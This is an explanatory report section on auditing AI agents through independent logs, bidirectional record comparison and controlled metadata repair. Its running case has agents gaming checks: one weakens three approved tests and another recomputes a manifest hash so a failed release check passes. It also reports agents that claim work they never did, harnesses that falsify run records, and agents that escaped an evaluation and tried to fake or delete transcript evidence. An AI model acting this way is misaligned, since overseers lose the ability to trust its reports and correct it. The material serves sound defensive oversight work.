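Zhao and colleagues invented the firm's records as a teaching example and have not tested the method on a real agent. At the start of the case, the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which shows that the agent may email any outside address and that an approval step is switched on. The auditor cannot yet tell whether the March claim is true, because a configuration contains no emails.

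The auditor then obtains the three logs and looks up tx-19, an email from 4 March. The server logged a user's approval of a grant at 10:02:11, and the gateway logged the delivery at 10:02:15. The recipient and the attachment's hash match in all three logs, so this email met the policy. To verify the whole claim, the auditor still has to find the same match for every other delivery in March.

Email tx-23 went to a press address on 6 March, and the gateway confirms the delivery. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat interface under the same user's account, but no grant. If the server's log is complete and also contains no grant for this email, the email contradicts the March claim, regardless of what the other emails show.

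The policy requires a grant from the server, but the agent's own interface wrote this confirmation. A draft internet standard on agent identity likewise states that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". The user may well have clicked "yes" and meant it, but the verdict is only about the policy, not about what the user intended or who is legally responsible.

The agent's log contains no grant for tx-31, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. There may have been a grant, but the auditor can't confirm it, so this email is undecidable. The auditor should report the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure.

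Finally, the agent's log is signed and chained, and every signature verifies, but it lists three emails with attachments and the gateway's log lists four. When sources conflict, AS 1105 requires the auditor to do the further work needed to resolve the matter. The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route that bypassed its log, the entry may have been lost, or a person may have used the agent's account. The server has no matching grant, but the email is undecidable until another record shows who sent it. If the firm had given the agent an account that nobody else could use, the gateway's log would have shown who sent the email.

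### Why one exception is enough to refute a claim but not to support it

Zhao and colleagues prove that the difference between contradiction and support follows from who writes the records. Their model has two kinds of writer, the audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) and independent writers such as the mail gateway. The audited party may leave actions out of its records, but it never records an action it did not take. An independent writer accurately records what passes through it, and the audited party cannot change those records.

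A "world" is a possible history of the period, including its records, that fits this model. A decision rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

If two worlds, w₁ and w₂, produce the same records, R(w₁) = R(w₂), but the claim is true in w₁ and false in w₂, then a sound rule must return "undecidable" in both. This lemma holds because the rule's only input is the records, so it gives the same verdict in each world. "Supported" would be wrong in w₂, and "contradicted" would be wrong in w₁.

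Suppose an agent's log lists emails *a* and *b*, both with valid grants. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may also have sent *c* without a grant and left it out of the log. Nobody who reads only the log can tell which happened.

A claim of compliance is easier to contradict than to prove. If the records show an email in scope, and the complete log of grants contains none that covers it, then a violation must have occurred, and further records cannot change that. This is why tx-23 was enough to contradict the claim.

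Three corollaries describe when support is impossible.

**Coverage.** If a violating action could always be added without changing the independent records, a sound rule can never return "supported". That verdict would be wrong if the claim is already false. If the claim is true, the audited party could have committed a violation and omitted it from its own record. The claim would then be false but all the records would be the same, so the lemma rules out "supported" in this case too.

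**Authorization.** Suppose the policy requires a person to approve each action along with the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient and the attachment. If the independent records fail to show this approval for even one action, no sound rule returns "supported", because the same records could exist if nobody had approved it. The agent's log can't fill the gap. It may show an approval that nobody gave, since the model rules out invented actions but not invented approvals. A grant that names the agent but omits the recipient is also insufficient, because it doesn't show that anyone approved the recipient.

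A person can grant permission for a defined batch of emails instead of approving each one. Zhao and colleagues prefer this because a person who approves actions one at a time may start approving them automatically.

**Integrity and completeness.** If the coverage corollary's condition holds, signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints of the audited party's entries cannot justify a conclusion of "supported". When the party leaves out an action, the entries it did submit are unchanged and still verify.

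The proofs are only as convincing as the model's assumptions. One of these, that the audited party never invents actions, is doubtful for agents, which sometimes report work they never did. Without it, the argument for contradiction would be weaker. An entry in the agent's log would no longer prove that the action took place, so an auditor would also need the gateway's record. The three corollaries would still hold, since letting the agent invent actions only adds worlds that the auditor has to rule out.

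Meeting all three conditions doesn't guarantee support either. The gateway also has to be one that no email can bypass.

### Using the agent's log without relying on it alone

A signed, tamper-evident log doesn't settle the matter, though vendors sometimes offer one as if it did. The third corollary shows why, and the fourth email in the March case is an example of the gap. Complying with the law may not close it. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. But as Zhao and colleagues note, the article doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them.

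Throwing out everything the audited party wrote would be just as wrong. In the March case, the agent's own entry established that it had sent tx-23, but the gateway could not establish that the agent had sent the fourth email. Comparing the agent's log with the gateway also exposed the missing entry.

Soundness is also a stricter test than auditors apply to themselves. A sound rule must never be wrong in any possible world, whereas an auditor has to reduce the risk of error to an acceptably low level, and may use samples and disregard immaterial errors. Zhao and colleagues don't address those practices. They also describe an independent record as only one way to rule out an unrecorded violation. Suppose the security team has configured the network so that the agent can send email only through a program that writes the log entry first. An auditor who has tested that restriction has good reason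 to believe the log is complete, but that reason depends on a control the agent doesn't run.

The same reasoning applies to the payment company's three edited tests. Suppose the company claims that the test owner approved every change to the approved tests in November. The repository's history shows the three edits, recorded under the agents' shared account. If the test owner's approval log is complete and contains no approvals for those edits, the two records contradict the claim, and most of that evidence comes from the agents' side. If the history showed no edits, the claim still couldn't be settled, because both agents can write to the repository. The company would need a record of changes that neither agent can alter.

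## Keeping a second record outside the agent's control

To establish what its agents did in November, the payment company needs a second record of each run, written by a separate process that neither the agents nor their harness can alter. This is possible because the harness has to send text to a model and act on files, programs and networks, and another process can copy that traffic on the way.

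### Four places to write it

Suppose the first agent rewrites the three approved tests with a short script, runs the suite and pushes the result to the company's code repository. A second record would show different parts of this depending on where the company writes it.

| Place | What the record would show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Between the harness and the model | The script the model wrote, and the test output the harness sent back to the model | Whether the script really ran, and any output the harness never sent back |
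| Between the harness and its environment | The script starting, three files changing, and the test process ending in success or failure | What the model asked for, and often what the test process printed |
| At a gateway for outside services | The push to the repository | Changes on the agent's own machine, and pushes by any other route |
| At the model provider | The same requests and replies as in the first row, in a copy the company cannot edit | Everything that happened outside the model |

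The first kind of record needs a logging proxy, a small program that forwards each request and reply and keeps a copy. The second needs more parts, and *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes three: a wrapper around the agent's tool programs, an interceptor for shell commands, and a background process that watches for new, changed and deleted files. The agent's user account cannot write to the wrapper's log directory, and a separate process compares these logs with the agent's own record. This establishes which tools the agent called and with what inputs, but the only evidence of its reasons for calling them is what the agent itself reports.

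A gateway has to be impossible to bypass, and it also has to record each action separately. In an experiment in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026), an agent had a tool that could run a whole script in one call. The agent carried out 86% of its 1,283 actions through such scripts, and the gateway logged each script as a single call.

The provider's copy is useful because the company cannot rewrite it. It misses whatever the proxy's copy misses, so it adds no new facts about the run. A company that runs a model on its own machines has no such copy. The copy is less independent if the model provider also wrote the harness, as OpenAI did with Codex and Google with Gemini CLI.

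Records written outside the harness contain less context. A file watcher may record that a process changed a test file but not which agent started the process or for which task, so somebody has to match the entries to the run. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that most logging systems sit inside the agent's own software. A smaller group captures activity at an outer boundary, and a few systems combine the two.

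### What current agents record

*Hearsay* examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. None had one. Thirteen kept nothing of the kind, and the other three kept only an append-only log written by the framework itself. A language model read the code and had to quote a file and line for each verdict. A model from a second vendor agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts and also found no framework that passed. Human annotators checked other parts of the audit but not this one. The audit excluded products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

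*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) reviewed the documentation of eleven tracing tools and found none that makes stored traces tamper-evident. The three big cloud providers' services did not sign or chain their records of individual model calls either.

NovaFabric is an experimental system that saves an agent's run in a signed, timestamped file. In ten test scenarios, it recorded every expected model call and every expected call to tools that use MCP, a common protocol for connecting agents to tools. Its completeness was only 65% when measured against all the kinds of evidence each scenario was supposed to produce, because it does not yet capture some kinds of event. Like any signed log, the file also depends on the honesty of whoever holds the signing key.

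Harnesses can lose part of a run without anyone tampering. SWE-agent, a popular coding harness, can handle only one tool call at a time. If a model's reply contains several, SWE-agent rejects the whole reply and asks for just one call. It saves neither the rejected reply nor the message rejecting it. *Hearsay* tested SWE-agent exactly as released, with GPT-5.5, and found that 37 of the 412 tool calls the model sent were missing from the records, affecting 19 of 28 runs. SWE-agent had rejected 21 of them because they arrived together and 14 because they carried an argument it does not accept. *Hearsay* could not explain the other two.

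The rejected calls never ran, so omitting them hides what the model tried to do but not any change to a file. If the payment company asked whether its agent had ever tried to edit the approved tests, a record like this could wrongly suggest that it hadn't. Of the 365 unaltered records that the researchers compared with a second record, 33 would have misled a reader, and 31 of those came from one harness, SWE-agent.

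### Why careful reading is not enough

*Hearsay* tested whether a good enough reader would notice when a run record is false, using five harnesses and fourteen programming tasks. Eight tasks recreated failures from real production incidents, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software issues. All five harnesses ran every task twice with Claude Sonnet 5 and twice with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and three also ran every task twice with GPT-5.5, for a total of 364 runs. No run lasted more than seven minutes.

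For the main reading test, the researchers copied 115 records from the Claude runs and, in each copy, removed an entry, changed one (for example, from a failing test to a passing one) or added one for an event that never happened. They refined the alterations until a strong model, shown both versions side by side, could not pick the altered one significantly more often than chance. Three models and a panel of volunteers then judged the copies one at a time, without seeing the originals.

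| Reader | Altered records flagged | Clean records flagged | Evidence the reader called corroborated | Evidence actually corroborated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 87% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% | 96% | 41% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 94% | 48% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% | not measured | not measured |

Claude was the best at telling altered records from unaltered ones, but it still missed half of the alterations. It also had a 5% false-alarm rate, so if one record in a hundred were altered, about nine in ten of its alarms would be false.

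The last two columns come from a separate task, in which the models read unaltered records, explained the fault in the code and quoted their evidence. They named the fault in 74% to 91% of runs. But they overestimated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, how much of their evidence rested on something other than the agent's own words. The standard was lenient, since tool output counted as corroboration even though the harness had recorded it. Only 16% to 22% of the quoted passages came from material written outside the harness.

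Omissions are especially hard to notice. In another test, the researchers made the harness aider leave the model's reply out of its record in 14 runs, then asked two models directly whether each record was faithful. Neither model could tell records with a missing reply from complete ones. Claude called 7 of the 14 incomplete records unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek called 8 of the 14 incomplete records unfaithful, and 11 of 14 honest ones.

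Giving the models the second record to read as well barely changed how often they named the fault. The researchers did not test whether it would help the models spot alterations, and instead had a program compare the two records.

### Comparing the two records in both directions

In the *Hearsay* setup, one process logs the traffic between harness and model, and the processes started and files changed in the environment. The comparison then works as follows:

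1. A program splits the run record into units. A unit is one piece of the agent's text, the arguments of one tool call, or one tool output.
2. The program looks for each unit of the second record in the run record. Any that are missing are omissions.
3. It then looks for each unit of the run record in the second record. Any that are missing are additions or rewrites. The researchers call this step the reverse check.
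4. It discards findings that match a short list of exemptions, such as a warning that the harness legitimately added itself. The exemptions depend on where a unit sits in the record and never on what it says.

Step 2 finds units in the second record that are missing from the run record, and step 3 finds units in the run record that are missing from the second record. Suppose the second record contains units *a*, *b* and *c*, where *c* is "237 of 240 tests passed". The harness leaves out *b* and changes *c* to *c′*, "240 of 240 tests passed". Step 2 then finds *b* and *c*, and step 3 finds *c′*. Step 2 alone would miss a sentence that the harness had added without replacing another.

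Each unit has to match a single entry word for word, apart from formatting, so that a false unit cannot pass by mixing two genuine ones. Each record format needs its own splitting rule of 15 to 26 lines of code.

*Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026) proposes a simpler two-way comparison between changes in the environment and successful actions in the audit log. It matches them only by action type and target. A change with no log entry means something bypassed the controls, and an entry with no change means the logged action did not happen. If the log shows an approved edit to one file but the edit lands on another, both kinds of mismatch appear. The comparison cannot catch an agent that only reads and leaks data, because that agent changes nothing in the environment.

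The *Hearsay* researchers tried their comparison under increasingly realistic conditions:

| Test | False records reported | Clean records flagged by the reverse check |
|---|---|---|
| aider falsifies its record as it writes | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Altered copies of the Claude runs, with the original available | 98 of 115 | not measurable |
| Altered copies of the DeepSeek runs, one record at a time | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 under the exemptions named beforehand |
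| Altered copies of the GPT-5.5 runs, with all rules fixed in advance | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

In the first test, aider either left out the model's reply or added a claim that every test had passed. Its own hash chain still passed verification in all 28 runs. The failure to detect the missing replies is an example of the limit that Zhao and colleagues proved.

The last test is the best evidence, because the researchers had committed the rules and exemptions before any of those records existed. The reverse check flagged every clean record when they compared it with the second record of a different task's run, so loose rules don't explain the absence of false alarms. Still, zero false alarms out of 84 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.5%, even treating the runs as independent. The researchers later added the two remaining harnesses under the same rules. The reverse check again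 flagged none of 56 clean records, and the comparison reported 52 of 56 alterations, though 5 of the 52 counted only after a correction to the scoring script.

Even in the GPT-5.5 test, an auditor would have had some findings to sort through. The omission check flagged 15 of the 84 clean records, and all the tool calls it reported missing had really been dropped by SWE-agent.

### Where the comparison fails

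Most of the 37 false alarms in the DeepSeek test had the same cause. When a run ends, the harness often records a final tool output that it never sends back to the model, so the traffic between them contains no copy and the reverse check treats the output as fabricated. The researchers had foreseen this for one record format and then found it in two more. With exemptions for those formats and a few other cases, only 1 of the 115 clean records was flagged, but the researchers wrote some of these exemptions after reading the records.

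A coding agent often runs the tests last, so the exemption creates a blind spot where a false entry could do the most damage. The one rewrite missed in the GPT-5.5 test was in the output of such a test run, where the researchers had changed "FAILED" to "PASSED". The payment company could avoid depending on this output by having its own test runner repeat the suite after the agent finishes.

A harness can also give the model false information. If it changes a failing test result before passing it on, the same false result appears in its run record and in the traffic with the model, so the two agree. The researchers built a harness that did this. The falsification took effect in 11 runs, and the record of the environment revealed it each time because the test process had exited with a failure code. The same check raised no alarm in 14 runs without falsification. A company that can afford only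 the logging proxy would miss this kind of falsification.

In an adversarial test, the researchers found a weakness in the comparison and repaired it.

These results come from five harnesses, fourteen short tasks and a single operator, the party that runs the system and its second record. Longer runs could produce more findings that need explaining, because some harnesses shorten or summarise old material. For example, the harness cline keeps long files in shortened form, and the omission check reported this on 6 of cline's 28 clean records.

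Keeping the second record adds modest overhead. It delayed each model call by about a thousandth of a second. The record has to hold 1.08 times as much data as the run records it checks, including one copy of those records. In the researchers' setup, it took up 2.78 times as much space as the run records because two harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step and the system kept every version.

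### Actions missing from every record

Two records can miss the same action, particularly if they share equipment. To test this, Theodoro replayed recorded agent sessions and, for 15 to 45 seconds, shut down the programs that forwarded two different logs. On average, about 7% of a run's actions left no trace in either log or in the final state of the system.

If a trusted counter numbers every action, the gaps in the numbering reveal the losses. Otherwise the missing actions can sometimes be estimated with capture-recapture, a method that biologists use to count animals from overlapping samples. Suppose that 180 actions appear both in the logs and in a snapshot of the final state, 100 appear only in the logs, and 20 only in the snapshot. The snapshot shows 180 of the 280 logged actions, or 64%. If it also shows 64% of the actions that the logs missed, the number that appear nowhere is

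(20 × 100) / 180 ≈ 11

In Theodoro's main experiment, the 95% interval around this estimate contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. Without the snapshot, the interval based on the two logs contained it in only 10 runs, because both logs had lost the same actions. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs for technical faults such as late calls. If those runs all count as failures, the result no longer clearly meets the 90% target set in advance.

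The estimate can also be badly wrong. In simulations where losses were slightly more common among actions the snapshot could not show, the interval contained the true number only 19% of the time. The estimate also fails when one entry covers many actions by a script, or when nobody can match entries exactly across records. It does not reveal these problems, so a company has to rule them out by examining how its logs work.

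For the payment service, this is a reason to send the proxy's log and the file watcher's log through separate equipment, and to save a snapshot of the repository after each run. The snapshot will not show that the agent changed a test and then restored it, but an outage in the logging system cannot erase the snapshot.

### Choosing what to capture, who holds it and what to leave out

A second record needs enough detail for somebody to reconstruct the action. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that shows a database call but omits the query and the data it returned, so an auditor cannot work out what the agent looked up. For each change to an approved test, the payment company would want the file's hash before and after, the account and process that made the change, and the identifier of the model call that led to it. Software outside the model's control should assign that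 identifier.

Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, recommends choosing which events to record based on risk. Approvals, permission changes, data transfers and calls to outside tools may each need an immediate entry in the outside record, while a company can protect routine messages in periodic batches. This saves money and exposes less private data, but nobody can recover an event that the company decided not to capture. The company should therefore decide what to capture before the run and not let the agents make or change that decision.

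Agents have already tried to interfere with their records. In 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an internal security evaluation, and about 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Brömme's summary of the independent investigation, agents tried to fake, edit or delete transcript evidence, and had limited success faking tool calls.

Whoever holds the second record should therefore be out of the agents' reach, which is easy to get wrong. In the first *Hearsay* runs, the harnesses inherited the password to the database that held the second record and could have added entries in the environment logger's name, though none did. For the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers gave each writer its own database account and confined the harness to a network whose only exit was the logging proxy. No connection bypassed the proxy.

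Keeping the second record outside the agent's control protects it from the harness but not from the operator, who owns the database and can delete its contents. If the company might be under suspicion, someone else has to hold a copy. For the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls, and every one matched the second record exactly. With cline and opencode, the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of the calls, so a company should test retrieval before relying on it. The company can also regularly give checkpoints of the second record to an outside party, which does not need to see the contents.

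A second record of model traffic often contains sensitive data. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, note that private data can appear in an agent's intermediate messages even when nobody means to show it to the user, and the second record copies those messages too. Brömme's solution is to keep the contents in storage with controlled access and publish only hashes. A plain hash doesn't protect short or predictable data such as phone numbers, because anyone can hash every possible number and see which one matches. The company should therefore add a secret random value before hashing.

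Passwords and access keys should be removed before an auditor receives a copy. NovaFabric replaces them and attaches a signed statement that it has done so. After its rules were fixed, it removed all 14 types of planted credential and left 9 harmless lookalikes alone. Removing names can also leave the auditor unable to tell which agent wrote what. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) embed a faint statistical signal in each agent's text so that an auditor with the keys to the signal can still tell which agent wrote it, although this assumes that the agents cooperate.

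Redaction changes the evidence, so neither the coding agent nor the team that runs it should decide what to remove. The payment company could have its security team decide instead, keep the original under restricted access, and record who removed each item and why.

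## Annotating and repairing the metadata that checks rely on

People and agents can legitimately change existing records to redact information, add labels, convert dates, fix typing errors or fill in blanks. The danger is that a change can alter the result of a check that reads the record, as when the second agent's edit to the manifest turned a failed release check into a pass.

### Four operations

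The duty matrix has one entry for annotation and one for repair. In practice, these two entries cover four operations, which differ in how easily they can change the outcome of a check.

| Operation | Can it turn a failed check into a pass? | Who may do it | What to keep | What to rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a description | Only if a check reads the field | Anyone, if no check reads the field | Author and date | Nothing, if no check reads the field |
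| Normalizing a format | Yes, if the conversion changes the meaning or the check compares exact text | A conversion program that somebody independent has approved | The original text and the program's version | Every check that reads the field |
| Correcting a wrong value | Yes | A repairer who did not produce, log or verify the work proposes it, and someone else approves it | Old value, new value, reason, source, both names | The failed check and everything that depends on the value |
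| Filling in a missing value | Yes, if the check fails on a blank | As for a correction | The fact that the field was blank, the source, and the date of the entry | As for a correction |

Descriptions carry the least risk. If an agent adds a note that the test suite covers refunds, no result changes. But if the company later lets changes labelled "low risk" skip human review, whoever writes that label is helping to determine which changes get reviewed. Whenever the company adds a check, it should look in its inventory of records for descriptions that the check will rely on.

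Normalizing means writing the same value in another form, but a program can misread the value if the original form is ambiguous. Suppose a release went out on 20 March 2026, and a European test owner approved it late, on 3 April, writing the date as 03/04/2026. A program that reads this as an American date will store 4 March, and the approval will appear to have come before the release. Normalizing a file also changes its hash, even if the program only converts the line endings. The company should therefore normalize test files before the test owner approves them.

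Correcting a value has the most direct effect on a check, but an auditor can compare the new value with the old one, which isn't possible when someone fills in a blank. An engineer who remembers approving a test in October may add the missing approval in December, but the entry must be dated December and supported by evidence from October, such as an email. Without that evidence, the entry should be "unknown" and the check should fail.

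### Why a recomputed hash always matches

Let *x* be the test suite now in the repository, H the hash function and *e* the expected value in the manifest. The release check passes if

H(x) = e

The company had computed *e* from the suite it approved, so a pass meant that nobody had changed the suite since. After the second agent replaced *e* with H(x), the check compared H(x) with itself, so it would have passed even if the first agent had deleted 239 of the 240 tests.

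Good and bad suites now both pass with probability 1, so by Bayes' rule, a pass does not change the probability that the suite is bad.

The damage to a whole release process depends on how often this happens. Suppose that 5% of artifacts are bad, that a check catches 90% of the bad ones, and that good artifacts always pass. Out of 1,000 artifacts, 950 are good and 50 are bad, and the check stops 45 of the bad ones. If someone then repairs the metadata so that some of those 45 pass, the results are:

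| Mismatches repaired into passes | Good artifacts that pass | Bad artifacts that pass | Share of passes that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 950 | 5 | 0.5% |
| Half | 950 | 27.5 | 2.8% |
| All | 950 | 50 | 5.0% |

In general, if *p* is the share of artifacts that are bad, *c* the share of those that the check catches, and *r* the share of mismatches repaired into passes, then

share of passes that are bad = p(1 − c(1 − r)) / (1 − pc(1 − r))

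When *r* is 1, this equals *p*, and the company might as well not run the check.

The calculation assumes that repairs change only the metadata and that the share of bad artifacts stays at 5%. If producers take less care because somebody always clears their failures, the true figure will be worse.

The assumption that good artifacts always pass is the least realistic, because manifests do fall out of date. Suppose instead that one good artifact in ten fails for this reason. The check then stops 95 good artifacts and 45 bad ones, so about two-thirds of the mismatches are false alarms. An agent that repaired every mismatch without looking would be right more often than wrong, but 5% of the artifacts that passed would still be bad. A reviewer who examined what had changed in each case, cleared all 95 good artifacts and wrongly cleared one in ten of the 45 bad ones would reduce that to about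 1%.

A company can estimate *r* from its own history by counting how many mismatches ended in a change to the expected value and how many in a change to the artifact. If nearly all ended in a change to the expected value, either the manifest is badly maintained or the check has stopped working.

Changing an expected value is sometimes justified. *Embodied-BenchForge* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of agents that writes test questions for AI models that control robots. One question asked which utensil was immediately to the left of a red apple in a picture of a kitchen. The answer key gave "spatula", but both the picture and the simulator's object list showed a ladle. The system corrected the answer and the scoring key, then repeated the checks on the question.

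An answer key is an expected value, like the hash in the manifest. This correction was sound because the new value came from a record that was independent of any answer the key would score. If the system had copied the answer from a model taking the test, that model would have been marked correct whatever it saw. Similarly, the payment company can safely compute a new hash from the copy of the suite that the test owner approved, but not from the suite the check has just rejected.

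### Outside evidence that the company has handled

Auditors face a version of this problem with information that came from outside the company but reached them through it, such as bank statements and customers' orders. An outside source normally makes evidence more reliable, but the company may have changed the information before handing it over. Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, the PCAOB's evidence standard, addresses this for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. When the information is in electronic form, the auditor has to:

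1. find out where the company got the information and how it received, stored and processed it, including what kinds of changes it made
2. either test whether the company modified the information and evaluate the effect, or test the controls over receiving, storing and processing it

The SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024), which put the PCAOB's rule out for comment, gives the PCAOB's reasoning. To test whether a company has modified information it received, an auditor can compare the company's version with the original or with a copy obtained directly from the source. Some changes are harmless, such as converting a date from the European to the American format. Deleting entries, or improperly altering an amount, a quantity or a customer's details, makes the information less reliable even if done by accident.

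In response to requests for guidance, the PCAOB softened the second step. Its *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) lets auditors skip the separate testing if they conclude there is no more than a remote possibility that somebody modified the information in a way that would make it unreliable. They must base this conclusion on the risk of misstatement, the importance of the information and the results of their other work. The first step still applies, since an auditor who doesn't know how the company handles a file can't judge whether such changes are likely.

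The PCAOB staff guide *Examples of Evaluating the Reliability of External Information* (2025) shows when an auditor needs to separately test information that a company receives from outside. In one example, suppliers send invoices as PDF files, and the company stores them unchanged. Each invoice is a tiny part of the company's expenses and the risk is low, so the auditor needs no separate test. In another, the bank sends a daily feed of customers' payments, which the company converts into a format that its accounting system can record. To use this data to test whether the reported sales took place, the auditor has to compare a selection of payments with the bank statements or test the controls over the feed.

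The payment company would be in the second position if one of its agents downloaded the payment processor's list of calls and converted it for the auditor. The risk of a harmful change would be hard to call remote, because the agent can write to the file and its task ends once the mismatch disappears. The company would also have less reason to want the exemption, because a program can compare every entry with the processor's original at almost no cost. The company should keep that original or let the auditor download it directly.

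### Correcting entries, drug records and build provenance

Bookkeepers have long corrected records without hiding the mistake. If a $540 rent payment went into the ledger as $450, the bookkeeper leaves that line alone and adds a dated entry for the missing $90 that refers to the first one. The total is now right, and anyone can see what was wrong and when somebody fixed it. Auditors still examine such entries for signs of fraud, because an adjustment can also conceal a theft.

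The payment company could keep its manifest in the same way. Each new expected value would go on a new line with its date and any approval, and the release check would use the latest approved line. The second agent's unapproved hash would then have appeared below the original, and the check would have ignored it.

US drug manufacturers have to follow a similar rule for electronic records. Under 21 CFR Part 11, they must keep a computer-generated, time-stamped audit trail of entries that create, change or delete a record, and a change may not obscure what was there before. *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP*, nonbinding guidance from the Food and Drug Administration in 2018, adds a separation of duties by suggesting that the system administrator, who can alter files and settings, be independent of the people responsible for the records' content. Otherwise, a laboratory manager who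 was also the administrator could switch off the audit trail, change a failed test result and switch the trail back on.

RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs, reported that the agency wrote the guidance after its inspectors found a growing number of data integrity violations. Some had led to warning letters, import alerts and court-approved settlements. According to FDAnews' *Draft Guidance Seeks to Clarify Basics of Data Integrity*, an earlier draft also advised companies to list everyone who can alter manufacturing data and to avoid shared logins, so that they can identify who made a change. The payment company's shared agent account goes against the advice on logins.

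Software engineers go further and take the job of recording provenance, the account of how a piece of software was built, away from the producer. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), a specification from the Open Source Security Foundation, grades how far people can trust that account. At the first level of its build track, provenance only has to exist. At the second, a hosted build platform, rather than the code's author, must generate and sign it. At the third, the platform must also isolate builds from one another and keep the signing key away from the build steps that the author defines.

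Under such a scheme, the natural way to repair wrong provenance is to rebuild. If the platform recorded the wrong version of the source, an engineer fixes the cause and runs the build again, and the platform issues a new statement. This suits agents because rebuilding takes them little effort and they never need permission to edit the record. However, the protection covers only facts that the platform can observe. The platform can establish which version of the code went into a release, but not whether an agent weakened three tests before the build started.

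### How AI pipelines handle repairs

Several recent projects that use AI models to produce or label data have repair rules much like the bookkeepers'. *Canonical Procedural Actions* (Li, Li and Cheng, 2026) used models to label what customer-service agents were doing at each point in a conversation, from a fixed list of 24 labels. A program then checked that every record used a permitted label and cited events that existed.

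When a record fails such a check, changing its label to the nearest permitted one is a quick way to make it pass, but the record then contains a judgement that no annotator made. Li and colleagues forbid this and require that a failed record be rejected, labelled again or kept as an explicit problem case. The labelling model may also abstain or propose a new label. People can consider a proposal for the next version of the list of permitted labels, but it never changes the current version. Of the 4,058 records in the main run, five were abstentions and three were proposals, and all eight stayed in the data.

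All 4,058 records passed the mechanical checks. As Li and colleagues point out, this shows that the records have the right form, not that the labels are true. They also compared two separate labelling runs on 32 conversations. The overlap between the labels was 0.982 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it fell to 0.798 when a match also required the same supporting events. The lower figure is not an error rate, because either set of events might be sufficient, but it does show that two annotators can agree on a label while citing different events to support it.

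The same study gives a statistical example similar to the recomputed hash. When Li and colleagues merged all 24 labels into one, the overlap rose to 0.986, even though the labels no longer distinguished anything. "Repairing" disagreements by merging labels would therefore improve the score but lose information.

#### Keeping the original

Repairs can also affect work that nobody considered at the time. Guo and Wei (2026), in *From OCR to Analysis*, studied historical texts that a computer had read from scanned pages, often with errors such as "Madifon" for "Madison". They distinguish correcting a misread word, which brings the text closer to the page, from normalizing an old spelling, which may remove something a historian cares about.

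The same name-finding program processed three versions of the texts. It found 512 different names in the uncorrected version and 566 in the version with every correction, but 176 names had appeared, disappeared or changed form. With only the corrections that a person had approved, it found 523 names, and there were 74 such changes. This small pilot measured how much the results changed but did not establish which version was most accurate. Even so, a researcher who received only the corrected text could not have known that the results depended so heavily on the corrections.

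Guo and Wei can rebuild any version because they never overwrite the scanned text. They store each correction as a separate record with its position, the original words, the replacement, the kind of edit, its source (a rule, a model or a person) and whether somebody has reviewed it. Before applying a correction, the program confirms that the original words occur at that position. The record may also include a confidence score, but the score is uncalibrated and usually comes from the tool that proposed the edit, so an agent's confidence in its own repair is no substitute for someone else's approval.

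#### Repeating the checks

In Jiang and colleagues' system, a repair never relaxes the requirement that failed. The repaired item must pass the same checks as a new one, and an audit record links it to the previous version and to the requirement it violated. If no permitted repair works within the budget, the system rejects the item and keeps the record of the failure.

The system also records what each item was made from. When a check fails, the system looks for the earliest faulty item, then rebuilds it and everything derived from it. A wrong answer to one question may need only a new answer, but the same kind of error in many questions suggests a fault in the program that wrote them.

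Jiang and colleagues tested the parts of this process by removing them one at a time. Without verification and repair, the share of items that met all the mandatory requirements fell from 93.7% to 62.4%, and human quality scores fell from 91 to 68 out of 100. The human scores are the better evidence, since the system had been repairing items to meet those requirements. In a separate test on questions about drone images, removing only the tracing of faults to their source barely affected quality but increased the number of tokens (the units of text that a model processes) from 2.62 million to 3.93 million, so tracing mainly makes repair more efficient. The experiment did not separate the effect of repair from that of repeating the checks.

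How much to rerun depends on what changed. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, set this out for a collection of 61 programming tasks, each with its own requirements, tests and reference solutions. Their rules carry over to the payment service:

| What changed | What Feng and colleagues redo | In the payment service |
|---|---|---|
| Wording only | A review of the wording and the links to the tests | Confirm that the meaning is the same |
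| Tests | A search for existing solutions, and every run of the tests on the reference solutions | Run the whole suite on the current code |
| Reference solution for one stage | That stage and all later ones | Recheck the component and everything built on it |
| Software environment | Every result that used the environment | Discard earlier test results and run the suite again |
| Requirements | Everything that follows from them, including tests and solutions | Review the tests first, then the code |

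Before changing anything, Feng and colleagues' reviewers work out whether the fault lies in the test, the reference solution, the requirements or the environment. The payment company's second agent skipped this step and assumed that the manifest was wrong, although a mismatch shows only that two values differ. Feng and colleagues also leave earlier versions of a task unchanged when they issue a new one.

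#### When the provenance itself needs repair

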